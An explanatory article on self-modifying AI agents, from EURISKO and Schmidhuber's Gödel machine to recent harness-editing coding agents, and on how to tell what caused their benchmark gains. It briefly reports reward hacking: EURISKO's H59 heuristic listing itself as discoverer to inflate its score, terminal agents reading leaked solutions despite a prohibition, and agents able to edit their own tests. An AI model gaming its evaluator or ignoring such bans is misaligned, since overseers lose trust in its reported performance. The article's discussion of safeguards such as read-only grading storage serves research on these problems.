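# Self-modifying AI agents and how to tell what caused their gains

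## What a self-modifying agent is and which of its parts it can change

A self-modifying AI agent is an AI system that edits part of itself (its code, prompts, memory, numerical weights or learning rule) and then keeps working with those edits in place. The idea is older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces concrete algorithms for it back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1987. It became a busy research area only recently. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collected 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement, and the number of papers in the core of that collection grew from single digits per quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. In a typical result, an agent changes itself and then scores higher on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with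 a fixed way of scoring them. Whether the change caused the higher score is a separate question, and the answer depends on which parts the agent has and which of them changed.

### The parts, in one example

A modern agent is built around a foundation model, a large pretrained network that takes in text and produces text. Each call to the model produces a single answer. The harness, which some papers call the scaffold, consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn these single answers into sustained work. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, started from a harness of only 49 lines. It held a short system prompt, a tool for running shell commands, and a loop that calls the model, runs any commands in the reply, adds the output to the conversation and stops once a reply contains no command. Production harnesses such as Claude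 Code do the same job in tens of thousands of lines, according to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026).

A coding agent that edits its own repository can change the other parts too. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes one such agent, SICA. Its first version could open, close and overwrite files and run shell commands. It also had three helper agents and an overseer, a separate model call made about every 30 seconds to check whether the agent was stuck.

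1. The current version attempts a set of benchmark tasks, including 50 from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software. In this role it is the task agent.
2. An evaluator, meaning whatever turns an attempt into a score, grades the results. SICA's overall grade puts half the weight on task success, a quarter on low cost and a quarter on speed, and it halves the grade of a run that times out.
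3. The new version and its results go into an archive, the stored collection of earlier versions.
4. The best version so far gets a different job: look through the archive, find one possible improvement to the agent's code, and write it. In this role it is the improver.
5. The edited repository becomes the next version.

The procedure that chooses which version to modify, scores the result and decides what to keep is the outer loop.

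SICA's edits were ordinary software engineering. The first version could change a file only by overwriting all of it, which was slow and used many tokens, so the agent wrote itself tools that replace a range of lines or apply a diff. In the ninth round it added a tool that parses source code to find where a name is defined. Over 15 rounds, costing about $7,000, its score on the 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to a best of 53%. It improved little in a separate run on mathematics and science questions, which the underlying reasoning model already answered well without the harness.

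### Answers, the machinery behind them, and the machinery of change

People use "self-improvement" for at least three different things.

An agent can revise an answer, for example by writing a patch, seeing a test fail and trying again. This can work very well, but it leaves the agent itself unchanged. According to Chen and colleagues, refined outputs are lost when the episode ends, while changes to the harness accumulate.

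An agent can also change the machinery that produces its answers. SICA's diff editor is an example, since the agent can use it on every later task.

An agent can also change its improver, the machinery that produces changes. This includes how it reads the records of past failures, what it writes down between rounds, and how it chooses an edit. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement by whether a modification the system keeps alters how it produces the next one. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) puts it more plainly, contrasting "Does the system act better?" with "Does the new procedure teach better?"

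In SICA, the task agent and the improver run on the same code, so a better file editor can be used both to fix bugs and to edit the agent's own code in the next round. Robeyns and colleagues hoped that gains would compound for this reason. That is plausible, but shared code only guarantees that an edit reaches the improver. An edit that raises the score on bug reports may improve self-editing, leave it unchanged or make it worse, and the score doesn't show which. A recursive gain is an increase in the ability to produce further improvements with the same resources, and it must be measured separately.

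### What systems edit and what they leave alone

The most limited edits change only the text that the model reads. Many systems tune their prompts this way. In those that the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers, human researchers write the search procedure, and it stays the same while the agent learns. Editing memory is similar to editing prompts. Xu's agent keeps notes alongside its code on which past edits worked as expected, which judgments need correcting and what to try next.

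Agents can make a wider range of changes to their tools and control code. Shah and Kathrotia divide the editable harness into four components, one each for managing the conversation history, controlling the loop, translating the model's output into actions, and checking the work before the agent stops. They find the same inventions in many systems, such as a mandatory test run before the agent may finish and a counter that interrupts an agent repeating a failed command.

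Even simple edits of this kind can raise a score a lot. All four models in Xu's experiments soon added limits on command output and running time to their harnesses, along with a way to shorten old conversation history. On BrowseComp-Plus, which tests agents on searching a large body of documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 34% to 90% after five rounds of editing. The starting harness, which had 49 lines, had crashed on 65 tasks because a search printed more text than the model could accept, and the edited one answered 57 of them correctly. On the other four benchmarks that the agent had not seen during its evolution, the average rose by 1.58 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The large gain on BrowseComp-Plus therefore mostly reflects how minimal the starting harness was. Codex, OpenAI's engineered harness, scored 93% on the same benchmark with the same model.

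Systems differ in how much of this code the agent can change and in how it makes the changes. *Self-Harness* (2026) allows bounded edits to parts of the harness declared in advance. Xu allows changes to any file except a fixed interface that calls the model, executes commands and records the run. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an earlier system, Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its program while it is running. SICA instead writes a successor and starts it.

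Some agents can also change their improver. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which coding agents rewrite their own code, people wrote the step that works out what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the improver inside the editable program and starts it with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the codebase.

Some agents can also change their weights. *RSI-Env* (2026) is a test environment in which an agent may update both its weights and its harness. Ren and colleagues describe weight changes as slower, more expensive and more stable, and harness changes as faster and easier to undo. The deepest part an agent could change is its training rule, the procedure that converts experience into weight changes. Neural networks that learn to modify their own learning date from the early 1990s, and Ren and colleagues raise the possibility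 of adding this ability to today's foundation models.

Nearly every system keeps the evaluator fixed. Zhang and colleagues also prevent the agent from changing the task data, the foundation model, the number of rounds and, except in one side experiment, the rule for choosing which version to modify. They do this for safety, to keep runs comparable and to prevent cheating. An outer loop keeps whatever scores highest, so an agent that can edit the test can raise its score without getting better at the task.

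Systems differ in how firmly they enforce this boundary. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) instructs its coding agent not to modify tests or evaluation infrastructure. A written ban helps only if the agent obeys it, and Shah and Kathrotia cite terminal agents that read leaked solutions despite an explicit prohibition. They recommend keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. Chen and colleagues use the term "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for a system that rewrites its own definition of "better". Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their collection study the bounded kind, in which the standard of success is fixed.

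### A formal definition

Ren and colleagues write an agent at time $t$ as a pair, the weights of its foundation model and its harness:

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights and $\Sigma_t$ for the harness, which consists of prompts $p_t$, memory $m_t$, tools $\mathcal{T}_t$ and control logic $g_t$. The running conversation and other short-lived working state do not belong to the pair. Self-improvement is then a step from one configuration to the next:

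$$A_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}\big(A_{1:t},\ \mathcal{E}(\pi_{\theta_t,\Sigma_t};\ \Sigma_t,\ \mathcal{C}_t)\big)$$

The innermost term is the policy $\pi$, which describes how the agent behaves and is jointly determined by its weights $\theta$ and harness $\Sigma$. The execution $\mathcal{E}$ runs that policy on some tasks $\mathcal{C}_t$ and produces a signal, such as test results, a critique or a proposed edit. The harness appears a second time inside $\mathcal{E}$ because the agent may inspect its own prompts and tools as it works. The update rule $\mathcal{U}$ then uses the signal and the record of earlier configurations to make a lasting change. In SICA, this step rewrites only $\Sigma$ and leaves $\theta$ fixed. When a model trains on its own solutions, $\Sigma$ stays fixed, and a separate training procedure adjusts $\theta$ using data from the model's behaviour.

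The definition requires that the signal come from the agent's own execution and that the change last. The new agent does not have to be better, because the equation contains no score. Chen and colleagues point out that calling an agent better requires an evaluator. The update procedure $\mathcal{U}$ can stay fixed, but it can also change if the agent stores part of it in its own configuration and later edits that part. Ren and colleagues identify this as the case in which the improver evolves together with the system it improves.

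### Editing oneself and editing another agent

In many systems in this literature, a separate model, often a stronger one, reads the task agent's failures and rewrites its harness, so these systems do not edit themselves in the strict sense. Thirteen of the sixteen recent systems in Shah and Kathrotia's table use an external coder of this kind. Robeyns and colleagues decline to call an earlier system, ADAS, self-improving because its improver edits the task agent and never itself.

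This distinction affects how to interpret a gain. If a strong model writes a good harness for a weak one, the weak agent scores higher, but the knowledge came from the strong model. Xu calls this unsurprising and asks whether a frontier model can improve its own harness, with the same model and harness version used both to solve tasks and to make the edits. Across five varied benchmarks, on tasks not used during editing, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 4.95 points on average and GLM-5.3 gained 5.26. GLM-5.3-Flash, a weaker model, gained 1.93, which is within the noise.

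Changes that make an agent worse still count as self-modifications under the definition above. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, lowered its own score by 9.23 points. It added a rule to its harness that deleted old conversation history, and the deletions removed information that later steps needed, so runs grew longer. Luna treated the longer runs as useless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000.

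An outside editor can be small, and it does not always improve an agent more than the agent can improve itself. *Harness-R1* (2026) trained a dedicated editor of 9 billion parameters, rewarding it when the other agent did better after a patch. This editor reached 53.6%, compared with 48.8% for the much larger GLM-5.2 in the same role. In *RSI-Env*, a model improving itself beat two stronger outside teachers, Sol and Astra, on science questions, terminal tasks and factual recall when the instructions were directed at a capability. With guidance from the benchmarks, Sol did better than the self-improving model on competition mathematics, by 70.0% to 60.0%. These comparisons are weak evidence about self-editing because the models spent very different amounts of time. In the runs with reported times, the self-improving model used 25 to 29 of the 30 hours available, Astra four to seven, and Sol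 little more than one.

In an intermediate arrangement, the original agent edits all its descendants and its own editing procedure never changes. Researchers use this as a comparison, called a frozen-improver control. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing.

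### The attribution problem

SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% after it edited itself. The edits may well have caused the gain, but other factors could have contributed. The run spent about $7,000 on search compute, which is the compute used to produce and test modified versions, and nobody gave the unmodified agent the same sum for extra attempts at the tasks. Inference compute, which an agent uses to solve one task, is a less likely explanation because the average cost per problem across all the benchmarks rose only from $1.91 to $2.20. Selection is harder to rule out, because 53% was the best score among sixteen versions on only 50 tasks, the version just before it scored 27%, and the same tasks helped decide which versions the loop built on. People also supplied a capable first agent with its helpers and overseer, chose the benchmarks, and wrote the grading formula and the loop. Any of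 these could account for part of the 36-point gain, and the two scores alone aren't enough to determine how much.

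## Self-referential learning systems before language models

The problem of attributing a gain is much older than SICA. In 1981 EURISKO, a program that could edit its own rules, designed the fleet that won a national war-game tournament. Douglas Lenat, the computer scientist who wrote it, estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit and the program 40%, but he had no experiment to support those figures.

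Jürgen Schmidhuber later worked on three other designs. One is a neural network that rewrites its own weights (1993). Another is a learner that undoes a change unless it has earned reward faster since making it (1997, with Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering). The third, the Gödel machine (2003), may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. All these systems can change the mechanism that produces their changes, and they differ mostly in the test a change must pass to be kept.

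### Heuristics that edit heuristics

EURISKO grew out of AM, a 1976 program that explored elementary mathematics. AM started with concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to examine, how to vary it and which results are interesting. It progressed from set theory to arithmetic, but its heuristics never changed and worked less and less well in the new fields. Lenat therefore wanted a program that would find new heuristics as well as new concepts.

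As Douglas Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983), the program stores every concept as a record with named fields. One field, Worth, holds a score between 0 and 1,000 for how useful the concept has been. A heuristic is a record of the same kind, with fields for its conditions and its actions. Heuristics act on records, so they can act on other heuristics too. Lenat describes one case in detail:

1. The program had used a heuristic named H12 many times. Another heuristic recommends generalising anything with a long record of success, so "generalise H12" went onto the list of tasks.
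2. H12 had a quick test for whether it might be relevant, with several conditions joined by "and". The program made a copy in which "or" joined them.
3. The copy passed the quick test much more often, but it turned out to be truly relevant no more often than before. The program deleted it.
4. The program then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace "and" with "or" in a condition. Each had only some chance of taking effect at first, while the program recorded how well it did. The and/or rule survived, along with a variant of one other.

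EURISKO kept a change if its records showed that the change had been useful, and other editable rules made many of those judgments. Lenat also stored the program's main control loop as editable records, but he reports that every attempt by the program to modify the loop produced bugs. Edits to its ordinary code went slightly better. In one case, the program replaced a general equality test with a faster, stricter one wherever it could. Most of these replacements broke something, but a few were improvements.

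EURISKO's heuristics could also edit the scores. One of the first heuristics it produced, H59, quickly reached almost the highest possible Worth, and Lenat's group couldn't see why at first. Whenever the program recorded a valuable new conjecture, H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could access all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard the group might add, so the group finally made a small part of the code inaccessible to them. More than forty years later, Shah and Kathrotia recommend the same remedy when they advise keeping grading scripts in read-only storage.

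### Dividing the credit for EURISKO's wins

The tournament game was Trillion Credit Squadron, part of the science-fiction game Traveller. Players design a fleet of up to 100 ships on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Each ship has about 50 parameters. Lenat typed in 146 records describing the game and a starting fleet of twenty large ships, similar to what most human entrants brought.

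EURISKO varied this fleet and simulated battles between the new versions and the old ones. It then compared the winner with the loser, proposed general rules that would explain the result, and tested those rules against past battles or in new ones. It used the rules that held up to guide later variations. The first variations were random, but the program soon had rules favouring more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. By the time Lenat wrote about it, the process had used 1,300 hours of processor time.

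EURISKO's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. In a typical battle, the opponent started with about 20 ships and sank 15 of EURISKO's in the first exchange while losing five. After four exchanges, the opponent had one ship left and EURISKO had 46.

Many of EURISKO's best ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit only cut the crew to 100 and did no harm. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made much of the old fleet illegal or useless, but EURISKO won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. Lenat says that most of its general heuristics about the game still applied, including one that recommended nearly extreme designs over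 fully extreme ones. The second win is therefore some evidence that EURISKO had produced knowledge that was useful beyond a single fleet design.

Lenat was in effect part of the program's outer loop. Roughly every 12 hours of machine time, he read through the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid, and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. His 60/40 split of the credit reflects this involvement, and he thought neither he nor the program could have won alone. He credits the program with all the innovative designs and design rules, and with recognising the importance of most of them. He credits himself with recognising the rest and with catching errors that would have wasted a great deal of time.

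That may well be right, but Lenat reports no run that would test it. He could have run the program without nightly human intervention, kept the starting heuristics fixed, or given 1,300 hours to a simpler search over fleets. Lenat argues that there were too many possible fleets for systematic or random search. He also notes that the game's designers had modelled the problem mathematically and concluded that about 20 giant ships were best. These are good reasons to doubt that a simple search would have won, but nobody ran one. The closest thing to a control is from a different domain, a simulation of biological evolution. Lenat reports almost no progress there with random mutations and rapid progress when heuristics guided them, but he gives no figures.

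A contributor to the online discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* argues that even 40% is probably too high for the program's share, because Lenat was promoting his software, and that EURISKO was mainly a tool for tedious simulations. The contributor is guessing at Lenat's motives and offers no new evidence about the runs. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes Lenat's self-modifying learner as "human-assisted" and "non-autonomous", which is hard to dispute.

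Lenat and Brown (1983), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, looked for the source of the programs' success in the language that people had chosen for writing the concepts down. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short program, written in LISP, that tested whether something was an example of the concept. The code for "set of sets" checked that a thing was a set and that each of its elements was a set. If AM changed "set" to "list" in both places, it got the code for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Because LISP is closely related to mathematics, small changes to short LISP programs often produced meaningful mathematics. Lenat writes that, seen this way, AM's success looks "much more like a fluke". As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same kinds of edits stopped producing much of value.

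In the early versions of Lenat's program, each heuristic had just two main fields, IF and THEN, and a field could hold more than a page of code. Edits to such code almost always ruined it. Over six years, Lenat's group split the two fields into dozens of specialised ones, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three. The same editing operations then began to produce useful heuristics. The redesign seems to have made the program better at improving itself, but people did much of that work. The program proposed some of the new fields, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

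This account is persuasive because the editing operations stayed roughly the same while the representation changed, but it is an after-the-fact explanation. Lenat admits that his criteria for a suitable domain are circular as an explanation, because he drew them from the successes and failures they explain. They also fit the inconvenient result that, after about 500 hours in mathematics, EURISKO had found 11 valuable new heuristics but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory.

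Ken Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, notes that AM did not fulfill its apparent promise, since no generation of automated mathematicians followed. He also observes that Lenat's attempts to explain his programs' problems were unusual in a field that normally dropped a project after a few examples. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, was harsher, calling AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies on why it succeeded and failed. I think both are right, since Lenat did offer explanations but nobody tested them with controlled runs.

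### A network that writes its own weights

In an ordinary neural network, a training procedure sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Schmidhuber's self-referential network of the early 1990s could change its own weights while it ran. Some of its output units specified the address of a weight as a binary number, and other units read or changed that weight. The network could change any of its weights this way, including those that controlled the reading and changing.

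Addressing weights one at a time is slow. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built a version that changes many weights in a single step. For an input $x_t$ and a current weight matrix $W_{t-1}$, it computes:

$$y_t,\ k_t,\ q_t,\ \beta_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(x_t)$$
$$\bar v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(k_t), \qquad v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(q_t)$$
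$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar v_t)\otimes\phi(k_t)$$

The function $\phi$ turns a vector into positive numbers that sum to one, and $\sigma$ maps a number to a value between 0 and 1. The outer product $\otimes$ makes a matrix from two vectors.

The top line produces the network's ordinary output $y_t$ and three quantities used to modify the matrix: a key $k_t$, a query $q_t$ and a learning rate $\beta_t$. The key specifies which part of the matrix to change. The middle line computes what the matrix currently returns for the key, $\bar v_t$, and for the query, $v_t$. The last line changes the matrix so that what it returns for the key moves towards $v_t$. Suppose the key picks out a single column, one number in that column is 2, the corresponding number in $v_t$ is 6, and $\sigma(\beta_t)$ is 0.5. The number in the matrix then becomes 4. At the next step, the key, query and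 learning rate all come from the changed matrix, so the network can also change how it modifies itself.

During training, gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, adjusts the starting matrix $W_0$ so that the network's self-modifications lead to good performance on the training tasks. This procedure is fixed, and the network cannot edit it. Nothing checks whether any individual self-modification helps. In the game experiments, the changes accumulate until the episode ends, when the matrix returns to $W_0$.

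Unlike Lenat, Irie and colleagues ran a direct control. They trained agents jointly on six video games from ProcGen, a collection of games whose levels are generated by a program, and tested them on levels they had not seen. One comparison agent had almost the same architecture and nearly as many parameters (959,000 versus 968,000) but lacked the part that modifies the weights. Another, DeltaNet, uses a network with fixed weights to rewrite a separate network's weights.

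| Agent | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| No self-modification | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| DeltaNet | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| Self-referential matrix | 34.6 | 20.0 |

These scores are normalised and averaged over the six games, with standard deviations between 1.7 and 1.9 points on the test levels. The self-modifying agent did clearly better than its counterpart without self-modification. When the researchers reset its weight changes at fixed intervals, its test score fell to 16.1, so the advantage depended on letting the changes accumulate. Together these comparisons are good evidence that changing weights at run time caused the gain.

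The case for self-reference is weaker. DeltaNet, which also changes weights at run time but keeps the part that makes the changes fixed, scored only 1.4 points lower than the self-referential network. The two were about equal in image classification, where a model has to learn new categories from a few labelled examples. With five examples per category on the photograph dataset Mini-ImageNet, DeltaNet did slightly better, at 62.7% against 61.4%. The self-referential network did better when the task changed partway through, from classifying handwritten characters to classifying photographs. It classified 53.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 50.4% for DeltaNet. That difference is modest, given that one would expect an editable way of learning to help a model adapt to a new task.

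Differences in compute or memory could also explain the gain. The ProcGen agents trained for the same number of steps, but not with the same compute. The self-referential network processed about 1,700 steps per second, compared with 2,300 for DeltaNet and 3,500 for an ordinary network. Irie and colleagues acknowledge that changing weights is also a form of memory. But they chose games that don't require memory, and an agent with a conventional memory module scored only 15.7 on the test levels, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the gain. They did not directly measure the ability to self-improve, which they leave to future work. They also warn that the network's changes to itself are not guaranteed to keep serving the objective it was trained on.

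### Undoing changes that do not speed up reward

The success-story algorithm tests changes to a learner while the learner is running. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering described it in 1997 in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*. The learner's policy is everything about its behaviour that can change, and may include the instructions for changing the policy. Before each modification, the learner saves the time and the old version of whatever it will change. At times that the policy itself can determine, the algorithm checks whether the surviving modifications form a record of increasing success.

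Let $R(t)$ be the total reward up to time $t$, and let $v_1 < v_2 < \dots < v_k$ be the times of the modifications still in place. The condition is:

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(v_1)}{t-v_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(v_k)}{t-v_k}$$

Each fraction is the average reward per unit of time from some starting point to the present. The average since the first surviving modification must be higher than the average over the learner's whole life, the average since the next must be higher again, and so on. If the condition fails, the algorithm undoes the most recent modification and checks again, repeating this until the condition holds or no modifications remain.

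The clock $t$ runs during everything the learner does, including working out and trying modifications. Suppose a learner earns 10 units of reward in its first 100 steps and then makes modification A. Over the next 100 steps it earns 20 more. At step 200 it makes modification B, spends 40 steps learning without earning anything, and then earns 0.25 units per step.

| Time of check | Average over whole life | Average since A | Average since B | Result |
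|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 200, just before B | 30/200 = 0.150 | 20/100 = 0.200 | – | A stays |
| Step 300 | 45/300 = 0.150 | 35/200 = 0.175 | 15/100 = 0.150 | B goes, A stays |
| Step 500, if no check came at 300 | 95/500 = 0.190 | 85/400 = 0.213 | 65/300 = 0.217 | Both stay |

At step 300 the learner is earning 0.25 per step, more than the 0.20 it earned before B. An evaluation that left out the 40 learning steps would therefore keep B. The algorithm undoes B because it counts those steps, and B's later gains haven't yet made up for the reward lost during them. That takes more than 200 steps, so the algorithm keeps B if the first check comes at step 500. An early check can therefore undo a valuable modification that is slow to show a net gain.

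Counting learning time in this way addresses one rival explanation for a gain, that the modified system simply used more compute. It doesn't address others, because the algorithm compares the periods before and after a modification without running an unmodified copy of the learner alongside. If the environment becomes easier just after a modification, or the learner gets lucky, the algorithm credits the modification. Later checks can correct a lucky result if the luck runs out, but they can't distinguish a useful change from a lasting improvement in the environment.

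According to Schmidhuber, learners of this kind solved a complex task in a partially observable environment with far more possible states than those in most published work at the time. He acknowledges that the method, which measures whether past modifications were useful, doesn't necessarily favour the best ones.

### Rewriting only after a proof

The Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite would be useful. It is named after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves. The starting program has two parts that run side by side. One solves problems and interacts with the environment, and can be any existing learning algorithm. The other searches for the required proofs.

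The goal is a utility function, typically the reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time $T$:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = \text{time}}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, including its code and memory, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $E_\mu$ is the expected value under a probability distribution $\mu$ over how the environment behaves. This utility function also includes the lost opportunity from searching for proofs, since the machine could have used that time to do something else.

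To prove anything about $u$, the machine needs axioms, the statements that it may use without proof. Schmidhuber lists several kinds:

- hardware axioms, which state how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- reward axioms, which assign values to inputs and costs to computation and physical actions;
- environment axioms, which state what the machine may assume about how the world reacts;
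- the standard axioms of arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings;
- axioms that describe the machine's own starting code, including the proof searcher;
- axioms that state the utility function.

A program can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, in the same way that some programs can print their own code.

The searcher tests short programs that generate proofs. Such a program can add an axiom to the current proof, apply a rule of inference to theorems already in it, delete a theorem, or turn an observation of the machine's own memory into a theorem. It can also nominate a candidate rewrite, called *switchprog*. These programs can alter a proof only through this fixed set of instructions, so no incorrect theorem can get in. The search ends when it proves the target theorem:

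$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)\big] > u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)\big]$$

The notation $s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=1)$ means the machine's state at time $t_1$ with *switchbit* set to 1. The machine hands control to *switchprog* if this bit is 1 and otherwise carries on as it is. The theorem is therefore that switching at time $t_1$ has higher utility than not switching. If the machine proves this before $t_1$ has passed, it sets the bit, waits until $t_1$ is over and runs *switchprog*, which can overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

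Schmidhuber's main result, which has a short proof, is that any such rewrite is "globally optimal". If the machine did not switch, it would keep searching and might find a better rewrite later, so the utility of not switching already includes the utility of those later rewrites. If waiting for one of them were better, the target theorem would be false, and a consistent system with correct axioms couldn't prove it. The same argument covers later generations, because the utility of switching includes the effects of every further rewrite the new program will make.

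The optimality claim means only that the rewrite is better than waiting for whatever this particular searcher would find in the time left. If the searcher is very slow, waiting is worth little, so a mediocre rewrite can count as optimal. The result also depends on the axioms. Anything can be proved from inconsistent axioms, so they would permit any rewrite. Even consistent axioms can describe the environment wrongly, in which case the system can make a harmful change on the basis of a valid proof.

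Within those limits, requiring proof prevents the kind of cheating that H59 represents. The machine may replace its utility function only if the replacement is better according to the current one, so large rewards under the new function aren't enough to justify the change.

### Why nobody has built a full Gödel machine

Finding the proofs is the most obvious difficulty. Schmidhuber's initial searcher runs in phases. In phase $i$, it tries every proof-generating program $w$ whose assigned probability $P(w)$ is at least $2^{-i}$, and gives each one $2^i P(w)$ steps. The search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest suitable program would, but the constant is about $1/P(w)$. If there are 10 possible instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, then $P(w) = 10^{-20}$, and the search takes around $10^{20}$ steps for each step of the right program. At a billion steps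 per second, that is about 3,000 years per program step.

Schmidhuber criticises earlier universal methods for constants of this kind. He argues that the Gödel machine, unlike those methods, can remove them by rewriting its own searcher. This is true in principle, but the machine has to use the slow searcher to find the proof that justifies the first such rewrite. He suggests adding useful theorems to the initial axioms, but leaves open which ones.

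Faster theorem proving would not be enough, because many useful changes can't be stated in a provable form. SICA's new file editor was useful because of how a large language model responds to tools and what real bug reports look like. Nobody has axioms that describe either precisely enough to prove that the editor would raise the expected score. Schmidhuber replies that probability axioms can handle uncertainty, and that scientists already prove theorems about learning in random environments. However, those theorems start from simple assumptions about the environment, and their conclusions are guaranteed only where those assumptions hold.

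By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore some improvements because it can't prove their value. Schmidhuber accepts this because, he argues, humans can't do much without a proof either. This is his weakest reply, since people often adopt changes after trying them out, and so did his own success-story learners.

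A subtler problem concerns trust between one version of the machine and the next. Suppose the machine reasons in a formal system $\mathcal{A}$ and considers a rewrite that keeps a proof searcher using $\mathcal{A}$. The new version will make further rewrites, and the current version can't predict them all in detail. To show that they will be good, it would like to rely on a general principle: if $\mathcal{A}$ proves that a rewrite is useful, then the rewrite is useful. In symbols, for each statement $\varphi$ of this kind, it needs

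$$\text{Prov}_{\mathcal{A}}(\varphi) \rightarrow \varphi$$

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, shows that $\mathcal{A}$ can prove this implication only for statements $\varphi$ that it can prove outright. The machine therefore can't give blanket approval to a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It would have to prove the value of each future rewrite now, which defeats the purpose of building a successor to find those rewrites.

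Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares analysed this difficulty, known as the Löbian obstacle, in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014). In their formal model, an agent that requires proof can fail to justify even obviously safe rewrites. Letting the agent reason in a stronger system than its successor partly solves this, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each generation then has a weaker system than the last, and if the initial strength is finite, it eventually runs out. Naive ways of letting an agent fully trust its successors can instead let it put off an important task forever, because at every step it can prove that a later version of itself will do the task.

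Schmidhuber's paper came out before this analysis, but two of its arguments bear on it. He writes that a target theorem covers all later rewrites, which rules out a destructive one. This explains what the machine would gain from having such a proof, whereas the Löbian obstacle concerns whether it can find one. He also points out that the machine needs to determine only whether switching has higher utility than not switching, not the exact utility of either. He suggests it might easily prove that doubling the speed of part of its searcher is worth the short time the change takes. That works if the machine can show directly that the time saved has some other use. If the benefit lies in finding future rewrites sooner, the proof must assume that those rewrites will be good, and the Löbian obstacle applies again.

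A practical self-modifying system therefore has to rely on evidence weaker than proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 uses benchmark results.

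## Agents that rewrite their own code and keep what scores better

An outer loop that tests each edit on benchmark tasks, instead of requiring a proof that the edit helps, can use any edit a language model can write. But the test doesn't guarantee that an edit is an improvement. A test on a few dozen tasks can favour a bad change, and every later version built on that change inherits it.

### A program that improves programs, applied to itself

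Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, tried this loop on something much smaller than a full agent. They wrote a short program, the seed improver, which takes a piece of code and a scoring function, asks a language model for better versions of the code, and returns whichever version scores highest. The improver is also a piece of code, so it can take itself as input. It then needs a score for improvers, which Zelikman and colleagues call the meta-utility:

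$$\hat u(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

Here $D$ is a set of tasks, each with a scoring function $u$ and a starting solution $s$, and $L$ is the language model. An improver $I$ is good if the solutions it produces score well on average. Each round of self-improvement is then a single step:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat u,\ I_{t-1},\ L)$$

In the main test task, a program had to predict the labels of new ten-bit strings from labeled examples. Each label marks whether a hidden subset of the string's bits contains an odd number of ones, but some of the example labels are wrong. With GPT-4 as the language model, the seed improver's programs were right about 61% of the time. Average accuracy over five runs rose in the first few rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use well-known search methods, such as keeping the best attempts and extending them, or accepting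 worse solutions early on to find better ones later.

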